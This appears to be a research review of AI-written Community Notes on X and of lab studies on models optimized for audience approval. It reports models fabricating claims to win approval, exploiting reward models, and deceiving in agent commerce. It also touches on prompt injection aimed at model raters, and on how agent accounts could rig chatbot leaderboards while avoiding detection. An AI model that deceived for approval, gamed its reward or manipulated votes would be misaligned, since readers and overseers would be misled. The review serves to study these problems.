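| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful notes per day, if X counts every note |
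|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

An AI writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can get about twenty times as many notes shown. Human contributors' notes, counted in a similar way, had a hit rate of 1.4% in June 2026. An AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day. If eight of the last ten verdicts on a writer's notes are Not Helpful, its limit drops to two a day.

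AI writers can choose only from lists of posts that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from questions such as "@grok is this true?". The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each of which has drawn several requests. The longest has about 24,400, and a single questioning reply can put a post on it. Half of the posts on the shortest list are more than ten hours old, while half of those on the longest are more than about three hours old. X opens the longest list only to writers with at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in the past 90 days, so successful writers also reach posts sooner.

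### How X's own writer works

X runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, and has published its code. The Community Writer uses the same interface as other AI writers and must meet the same admission rules and quotas.

The system first estimates how likely each post is to receive a note, from any writer, that gets shown. The model for this estimate uses the post's text, its views and replies, and how notes on the author's earlier posts have fared. It keeps only 17% of the posts on the longest list.

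Two versions of Grok, X's language model, then research each remaining post by searching the web and X. One follows long written instructions, while the other, CN Grok, needs only short ones because X has trained it on data about which notes people found helpful. Each model can decline to write or produce up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best.

Several more models then look for reasons to reject the draft:

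- One, also trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. It is more lenient on posts where more users have asked for a note.
- Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
- If the post contains an image or video, a third compares it with screenshots of the note's sources. A note that calls a video old, for example, must cite a page showing the same footage.

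After the software submits notes, it checks their ratings every minute and deletes any that will probably fail. It can delete a note after three ratings if confidence in the prediction is high enough, and otherwise waits for five. The prediction accounts for where each rater falls on the viewpoint scale. Deleted notes disappear from raters' screens but still count against the quota.

The table follows posts through these stages over 28 days in June 2026.

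| Source of posts | Posts | Kept by the selection model | With a draft | With a submitted note | With a shown note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest list | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Second list | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| Third list | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| Longest list | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 182,143 | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
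| Revisions | 37,388 | 36,632 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |
| Total | | | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 |

About one draft in six was submitted, and about one submission in eleven was shown as a note. The 240,000 drafts cover fewer than 240,000 posts, because a post can move from a longer list to a shorter one and can get a second attempt. However, the models may have written up to six versions of each draft.

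The quota applies to each account, not to each operator. The Community Writer submitted about 1,430 notes a day, nearly three times the limit for one account, so X needed several accounts. Unlike a Sybil operator, X lists those accounts in its published code.

### What it achieved with fewer ratings

In that month the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of shown notes, and its notes received 22% of all ratings. The other writers' notes together therefore received nearly four times as many ratings per shown note.

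Deletion probably explains much of the difference, since a note deleted after three ratings can't collect hundreds without a verdict. The choice of posts probably matters too. Notes on a contested claim, like the one about the Los Angeles vote count, can draw many ratings without any being shown, and the selection model is built to avoid posts that are unlikely to get a shown note.

Speed is another advantage. On posts that also had a note from someone else, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Its notes received 55% of all views of shown notes.

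Among posts with a shown note, 42% had proposed notes only from AI writers, and 30% had none from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI notes on the first group, found them helpful and did not write their own. But many contributors may never have seen those posts. The 30% with no AI proposals are clearer evidence that people still find posts that AI writers miss.

Human writers don't seem to have left in large numbers so far. The Community Writer's 40,000 submissions were 41% of the total, so everyone else submitted about 58,000 in the 28 days. People wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The June figure of 58,000 includes some notes from other operators' AI writers, so the number of human notes may have fallen slightly.

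### AI notes compared with human notes

R Street, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of platforms, studied all 424,000 notes from those seven months. X had shown 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human notes. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

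Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, got the opposite result on the most basic measure, the share of notes that X showed. They built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, publishing 1,614 notes. X showed 13.1% of these notes and 18.0% of the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. R Street compared AI notes with human notes on any post, including many that few people saw or that needed no correction. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, which gives their notes a better chance from the start. R Street's human total also includes notes saying that a post is not misleading, which AI writers can't submit.

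Li and Bakker's comparison has the reverse problem. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged a helpfulness score of 0.21, against 0.18 for the human notes, though the difference in how many would have been shown was too small to rule out chance. The lead was also narrow when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post: 71.0% of the pairs were ties, the AI note won 15.8%, and the human note won 13.2%.

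The AI notes' lead also depended on who was rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among raters in the center and on the left. Among raters on the right, the lead was only about 0.01, though Li and Bakker conclude that their notes were more popular across the political spectrum. A bridging formula would partly reward this pattern and partly attribute it to a left-leaning viewpoint.

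R Street estimates that the number of shown AI notes would nearly double if people rated the 7,040 that had too few ratings. This assumes that those notes are as good as the ones with enough ratings. Raters can skip notes that don't interest them, so the notes with few ratings are probably weaker and the estimate is probably too high.

### What training on approval selects for

Most of the Community Writer's parts have learned from raters' past decisions, including the models that choose posts, write drafts, reject them and delete notes. Such a system could improve its score by making notes more accurate, making them more persuasive, or sticking to posts on which raters easily agree.

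There is some evidence that this process favors accuracy. Raters rejected some factual errors by AI writers, so training a model on those ratings could teach it to avoid similar ones. The screenshot check examines evidence directly, but only on posts with images or video. Li and Bakker also matched the links in notes to ratings of news sites' reliability. The sites their AI writer cited scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for those people cited. But a reliable site may not support a note's claim, and Li and Bakker didn't check whether the cited sites did.

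AI and human notes differ most clearly in sourcing and tone, as shown by the reasons raters can tick for their ratings. Raters who criticized a note called it argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time when an AI had written it and 22.3% when a person had. Raters who liked a note praised its sources 58.2% of the time when an AI had written it and 51.2% when a person had. Critics ticked "incorrect" about equally often, 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones.

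Raters have good reason to reward neutral wording, because a fair note is more likely to persuade people who disagree with it. But a false note can be worded just as neutrally. These results show that the AI notes sounded fairer and looked better sourced, but they are weak evidence that the notes were more often right. They also don't show that the notes were less often right. Li and Bakker's writer, moreover, was not trained on ratings as CN Grok was. Laboratory experiments on models trained to win audiences, covered in the next section, test the danger more directly.

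The system's design supports the safe-topics explanation. On the longest list, the selection model discards about a quarter of the posts on which people's notes were later shown. The quota adds to the pressure to choose safe topics, because a writer that concentrated on divisive political claims and had a hit rate below 5% could submit fewer than 15 notes a day and would have access only to the shortest list. The rules therefore make easier subjects more rewarding, even if nobody tells the writer to avoid politics.

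R Street found that AI notes were shown more often than human notes on political posts (15.8% against 5.7%) and on posts about war and conflict (13.2% against 7.1%), so AI writers haven't abandoned these subjects. They may still choose the easier claims within them, but R Street sorted notes by keywords, which is too rough a method to detect this.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. In R Street's data, this was the reason for 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. AI writers corrected jokes or pointed out literal errors that were irrelevant to the post's point. R Street estimates that this took up about 6,900 hours of raters' time. Training on approval should make this kind of mistake rarer, and in this case a higher score would also mean better notes for readers.

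### What is known about accuracy

None of these studies had experts check a sample of shown AI notes against the facts. Medical professionals did this in 2024 for notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them accurate, but those notes predate AI writers, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of the notes X shows now. The evidence on AI notes consists of raters' opinions, the quality of the sites the notes cite, and individual errors.

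CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes the best-known error. In October 2025, the news channel MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI writer with the X-assigned name Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that falsely dated the video to 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

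The raters did their job, but the false note still did harm because contributors can see every proposed note and any of them can take a screenshot. The Community Writer alone submitted about 40,000 notes in June 2026, and about 36,000 of them never became public notes. Most of these were probably not false, but proposing far more notes than are shown gives people more material to misuse.

CJR also found AI notes written during Donald Trump's second term that treated him as a former president, including one that called him a "private citizen". Raters voted these down. Errors that obvious are easy to catch, but few volunteers would notice a misread statistic or a source that only half supports a claim, so the known errors are probably not typical of the ones raters missed.

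AI note writers can also invent links. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes an AI writer that Mahadevan runs for the journalism organization Poynter. An earlier version made up web addresses. The current one can cite only addresses returned by a search, and the software drops any draft in which the model has typed an address itself. X's admission check also looks for dead links, but it only measures the share of trial notes that contain them.

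Mahadevan's AI note writer at Poynter and X's own both decline to write notes on most of the posts they see. Mahadevan's stops if the evidence it finds is about a related claim instead of the one in the post. This protects accuracy better than a filter that predicts rater approval, because the evidence must match the claim before the writer drafts anything.

### Building a writer outside X

DiResta, who studies election rumors, built an AI writer to correct false claims about the 2026 midterm elections. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves each note before it goes to raters.

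Finding evidence was harder than she had expected. Many state and local government sites block automated visitors. An election official may explain an incident in a Facebook post that people can read but her software often can't. The writer then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation, which uses up the time automation was supposed to save.

Much of the evidence is on X itself, and outsiders have to pay for access to it, either directly or through Grok. New rumors are also hard to check, because someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate them, and on election day those people are busy. A language model can write up an explanation in seconds, but only after someone has given one.

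Nathan Young, an independent developer, ran the AI writer behind the first AI note that X showed. He reports in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team's notes had over 700,000 views in three weeks. According to R Street, his first version published too many mediocre notes, and it improved after he strengthened its filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

### Whether the platform has taken back control

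AI's share of the Community Notes shown on X averaged 11% in December 2025 and reached about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May, and described their operators as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* has followed AI's share since.

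In the autumn, X's paper and code revealed that the company ran most of the successful accounts. In *Briefing*, an article written with Indicator's reporters, DiResta (2026) found that six accounts using the Community Writer had written 55% of all shown notes in September and more than 90% of the notes that came from AI writers. R Street had based some of its policy advice on the belief that the best AI writers came mostly from individuals and other small operators, a belief that now looks doubtful.

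DiResta and her co-authors argue that X has regained much of the power that Community Notes was meant to give away. They allow that notes from X's Community Writer may succeed because they are better, but suspect that X's position also helps. Once deleted notes are included, raters found about 9% of the Community Writer's notes helpful, which is similar to other leading AI writers and lower than some of the most prolific people. They say X can afford to draft tens of thousands of notes with its own models and can search its own posts for free. Only writers with many shown notes can see ratings as they arrive, which they need to delete failing notes early.

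X's terms may widen the gap, because they forbid outsiders from training foundation models on X's content, while X trained CN Grok on Community Notes data. It is unclear whether the ban covers the notes and ratings that X publishes for download.

Miller and colleagues answer that AI changes how notes are written but not how X decides which to show. They say that the Community Writer gets no private information through the interface and that raters can reject anything it proposes. Anyone can copy the code. Coleman, the product's head, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shown proves that people value them.

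Each side is right about one part of the process. Raters can block a note that one camp dislikes, and X's ownership of the writer doesn't weaken that protection. But raters can only judge the notes that are proposed. If the Community Writer passed over certain accounts or kinds of claim, the gap would not show up in any helpfulness score. Coleman's argument is therefore good evidence that people accept the notes they see, but it isn't evidence about notes that were never proposed.

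People can still write notes on any post, which limits X's control over the agenda as long as they keep doing so. Neither side has tested whether the Community Writer neglects particular people or views more than human writers do. Even without bias, relying on one program is a risk because more than half of shown notes would be affected if X switched it off or an update made it worse.

### Letting contributors edit the machine

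X has also tried giving people a say in what a note contains. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, an experienced contributor flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to revise it.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 19,146 versions of such notes up to early May. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. Notes generally improved with revision. They improved most when people challenged the draft's main claim, especially if the challenge came from an active contributor. That finding rests on only 285 revisions, but it suggests that raters can improve a note's substance as well as its tone when they can explain what is wrong.

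Collaborative Notes nevertheless reached the public less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of raters. They also found that Collaborative Notes mostly covered posts that had no other notes, so part of the gap may arise because those posts were harder or less visible. Each new version of a note needs new ratings, and asking people to explain their objections takes more of the attention that the Community Writer was designed to save.

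## Laboratory experiments with language models as posters and raters

X's records show which AI notes raters approved, but not which were true. In a laboratory, researchers can give a model the facts, train it to please an audience, and count how often it departs from them. They can also use models as the audience, which is cheaper than recruiting people, but a model's approval may not mean the same thing as a person's.

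### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for approval in three simulated settings. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personas, who each commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on whichever message the majority picked. In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it why a message had won. Afterwards, the trained and untrained models competed on 1,024 new items in each setting, and a larger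 model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for false or harmful content.

The table shows the results of training with comments. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
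| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model's post said 80. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

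The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which is correct but depends on a very low starting rate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. The trained Qwen model again put disinformation in 4.79% of its posts, but the untrained model's rate was 2.70%, so the increase was only 77%. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so the difference between its two rates is probably noise.

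With this second audience, misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaigns rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The evidence is therefore stronger for misrepresentation in sales and populism than for disinformation. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The sales gain came from Llama trained without comments, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

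El and Zou also tested one trained model on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience had predicted this rate closely, at 55.9%. But the participants read only the two descriptions, so they couldn't have caught an invented feature. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize some fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

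### Competition without training

Later experiments have mostly tested related situations instead of repeating this one. Several found that models exaggerate without any training, because their instructions ask them to win. In *LCO* (2026), older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets to raise engagement, and the tweets grew more toxic in 50–80% of the runs. Explicit constraints greatly reduced this while preserving the gains in engagement.

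Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested newer models in a market where both the sellers and the buyers were agents. The goods were real programs that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. The researchers ran every program in advance, so they knew which of 360 questions it could answer. They showed each seller a real example of its program's output and told it only to get chosen more often. Sellers could rewrite their programs' descriptions before each of 19 rounds, and buyers chose programs by reading the descriptions.

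Under all five seller models, the descriptions came to include claims that the programs mostly failed to deliver. Four of the models exaggerated mildly, and buyers kept finding programs that worked. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied their most popular competitors until about half of their claims had no support in the output the sellers had seen. Once the descriptions were alike, buyers picked the first program in the list 61–79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.

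This matters for feeds because it shows how a model's judgment can fail when every writer optimizes for it. The buyers' choices came to depend on the order of the list rather than on quality or even persuasive wording. The large differences between models are also a reason not to apply El and Zou's percentages, which come from two small models, to current systems.

Deception can also appear when agents write to each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing commerce agents were misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims, even though the task was not designed to provoke this. Agents were more likely to write such emails when their stock was low or when they had received one themselves.

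### Rewarding accuracy instead

Asking models to be honest sometimes works. The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when told in one extra sentence to claim only what their programs returned. An instruction to be honest worked less well in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where four older models wrote product listings under pressure to beat their rivals, and 63–80% of the product features they added were invented.

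Yang and colleagues then tried to make honesty pay on a platform that can't check claims. The simulated platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. When a seller's complaint rate rises above a limit, τ (tau), the seller's reputation falls by:

c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

The platform sets τ just above the rate of mistaken complaints that honest sellers receive. The number c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers check less. In the paper, τ is about 0.075 and λ is about 3.6. A seller who gets complaints from 7% of buyers therefore loses nothing. If c is 1, a seller with a reputation of 0.5 who gets complaints from 17.5% of buyers loses 0.28.

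Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the software also reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what they had done. The reminder came after a fall in reputation and did not mention honesty. When the software kept the reminder in memory, fabrication settled at about 20% for Llama-3.3-70B and 16% for Gemma-3-27B. Explaining the reputation rule in every prompt left fabrication near 50%.

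This is encouraging for platforms that can't verify claims, but the complaints came from a formula, not real buyers. The formula assumes that many misled buyers find out and complain. A buyer learns whether a jacket is waterproof when it rains, but a reader may never learn that a post was false.

Training can also reward honesty directly. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model's deception rate was 21% before training, 23–25% after training that favored the business, and 17–18% after training that favored honesty. The researchers treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect, because the differences are small and the training was modest.

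Another method combines users' approval with a safety score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used the "Love" reactions that people gave a chatbot's answers. These reactions were biased against safety, and filtering the data hardly reduced the bias, so training relied on a separate score that penalized harmful answers.

Nobody seems to have repeated El and Zou's training with a bridging reward and then counted the false claims. *Supernotes*, the earlier experiment with merged notes, came closest. Its language model wrote many candidate notes, and a simulated jury helped choose among them, using predictions of how individual raters would judge each one. But this method selects drafts without training the model. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding originality as well when AI note writers are trained on a predicted helpfulness score, which would make the notes more varied but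 not necessarily more accurate.

### Whether models can stand in for human raters

A model that predicts an audience's reactions can be wrong, and a writer trained against it learns to exploit the errors. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such a case in a commercial chatbot. One version won 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model, which scores answers in place of users, yet real users engaged with it less. The developers now keep this win rate below 65%, because they treat a higher one as a sign that the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model.

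Language-model raters also prefer text written by models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, academic papers and films based on short descriptions. Each item had one description written by a person and one written by a model. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reply to Yu et al.* that the human texts were real product listings, published abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries, not careless work.

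*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed almost 22,000 of these choices. Language models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time. In a debate over the result, Yu (2025) noted in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models were not told who had written each text, so they may not have been responding to AI authorship as such.

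Żatuchin also tested whether models favor their own writing over that of other models. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, although the test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points. The models shared a preference for machine-written text in general, so a platform couldn't count on removing the bias by combining raters from several companies.

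In a hiring experiment, by contrast, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves, even with content quality controlled. The 2025 abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), puts the bias at 68–88% and says it was particularly strong against résumés written by people. Part of that figure may reflect the shared taste that Żatuchin subtracts, but the abstract also reports a preference over other models' résumés, so the two results don't fully agree.

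Machine-written text may sometimes be better. In a small preliminary test in *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), research assistants chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 167 times and the published ones 88 times, so a model that prefers GPT-4's abstracts isn't necessarily biased. For product descriptions, the same assistants preferred the human-written ones by 138 to 59, so bias is a more likely explanation if a model prefers the machine-written ones.

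Invented details also sway models. Yang and colleagues showed models two listings for the same product, one accurate and one padded with false features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the padded listing at least 95% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B chose it almost every time. The models had no way to tell which features were false, as is usual for a rater that judges a post by its text alone.

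Models and people also differ in what they treat as engaging. According to *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), when the goal is higher engagement, models add claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations, whereas real popular answers tend to be more emotional and expressive. A feed ranked by models might therefore be more sober than one ranked by clicks, but it would also reward anyone who makes a weak claim look well argued.

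Order affects models even when they compare only two texts. Żatuchin examined 27 test runs that recorded which text came first, and found that models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items. Showing each pair in both orders stops order from favoring either text, but it pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a real preference.

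Using several models together may help less than expected. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), neither a panel of language-model judges nor a single smaller model trained on human ratings agreed closely with people when rating feedback on stories. The panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with 0.43 for the smaller model.

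A post can also contain text addressed to the rater, such as an instruction to approve it, which is called prompt injection. Hidden requests for upvotes did poorly on Moltbook, but a platform can't assume that every attempt will fail. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a defense for a model that writes statements of a group's consensus. The model is trained on such attacks and rewarded when its statement keeps the intended meaning and matches the majority's position. A rater could be trained in a similar way to ignore instructions in posts, although kinds of attack that weren't in its training might still work.

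### Why copies of one model are not independent raters

If nine people each judge 70% of notes correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. Nine identical copies of a model with the same accuracy will all misjudge the same notes, so their majority will be right only 70% of the time.

Copies with different prompts, or with some randomness in their answers, fall between these extremes. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two raters' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The average of n raters is then about as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

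n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, a hundred raters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that number above five. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand raters are equivalent to about two.

A single model played all twenty personas in El and Zou's audience, so their votes probably gave much less information than twenty independent votes. Bridging is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on agreement between people who differ. If a platform asks one model to rate a note as a liberal and then as a conservative, both ratings depend on what that model has learned. If it has learned a false claim as fact, both personas may approve a note that repeats the claim, and the score will count this as agreement between liberals and conservatives. The Diverse Approval feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge took this risk by having a language model predict both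 parties' reactions.

Using different models should lower the correlation, but Żatuchin's results suggest it wouldn't fall to zero. However, that analysis measured the models' preferences about writing, not how often models from different companies make the same factual mistakes.

### Votes on chatbot leaderboards

Automated voting can also distort leaderboards that rank chatbots by public votes, which are supposed to come from people. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the wins and losses into a rating for each model. A company that can recognize its own model's answers, perhaps by their style, could have AI agents vote for that model every time.

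If a model has won half of its 10,000 votes, another 200 votes in its favor would raise its win rate to 51%. That would add about seven points to its Elo rating, enough to overtake a close rival. Sites that rank models by votes use some form of the Elo scale, which comes from chess.

The main defense is to hide the models' names and choose the pairs at random. If a site shows 100 models equally often, each appears in 2% of comparisons, so an operator needs about 10,000 visits to cast those 200 votes. X's random sample of raters makes manipulation harder in the same way. But agents can easily make 10,000 visits, so a site would also need to limit votes per account and look for accounts that always back the same model. An operator could make such accounts harder to spot by voting normally whenever its own model wasn't in the pair.

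### Filling a social network with simulated users

Researchers also have models play all the users of a social network, which lets them compare ranking rules without a platform's cooperation. Törnberg and colleagues used this method in 2023 to compare how feed algorithms affect discussion across party lines. In 2025, Larooij and Törnberg tested remedies for people's tendency to connect with others like themselves and for the concentration of attention on a few accounts. Researchers often validate these simulations by checking that they reproduce known social patterns, which is a fairly weak test because a simulation can produce a familiar pattern for the wrong reasons.

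Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested ways to get people to engage with reliable news. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 15,000 users, each with an age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps, a user received 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. They dropped users who never did anything, which left 13,835.

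The researchers added news posts to the feeds of four groups. One group got two posts, another got four, a third got two at or near the top of the feed, and a fourth got two that appeared to come from celebrities.

| Feed | News engagements per user per step | Share of all engagement that went to news |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, under celebrities' names | 0.347 | 15.0% |
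| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

All the changes increased engagement with news, and position mattered far more than the number or apparent source of the posts. The researchers compared the results for added posts with a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), which put more news into people's YouTube recommendations. In that experiment, each percentage point of extra news in the feed raised the share of news in what people watched by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the increase was 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

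The simulated users matched real people only somewhat better than random clicking would have. A user who clicked on posts at random would score 1.0, because each extra point of news in the feed would bring one extra point of engagement. The experiments also differed in platform and in what they measured, as the researchers acknowledge.

The large position effect has no such check and is probably too big. Moving the same two posts towards the top made engagement about seven times as frequent. In Chan and colleagues' experiment with people, moving a post from the top to the lower half of a list cut its odds of selection by only about 40%. The tasks were different, but people and models also read differently. A person scrolls and may stop, while the model takes in all 40 posts as one block of text. In the unchanged feeds, 70% of the simulated engagement went to the first three posts.

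The number of simulated users doesn't solve this, because they were all copies of GPT-4o-mini. The study's very small margins of error measure variation among the copies, not the difference between the model and real people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), researchers matched simulated users one-to-one with human participants and gave them the same information. As the title indicates, the models did poorly.

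Simulations are more useful for finding out an effect's likely direction and cause. They can show, for example, that a rule helps by changing a post's position, because the experimenter can hold everything else constant. They can't reliably predict the size of the effect on a platform, which depends on how real users read, get bored and leave. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues found that people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on average and spent less time on Facebook. The simulation counted only engagement, and its users couldn't close the app.
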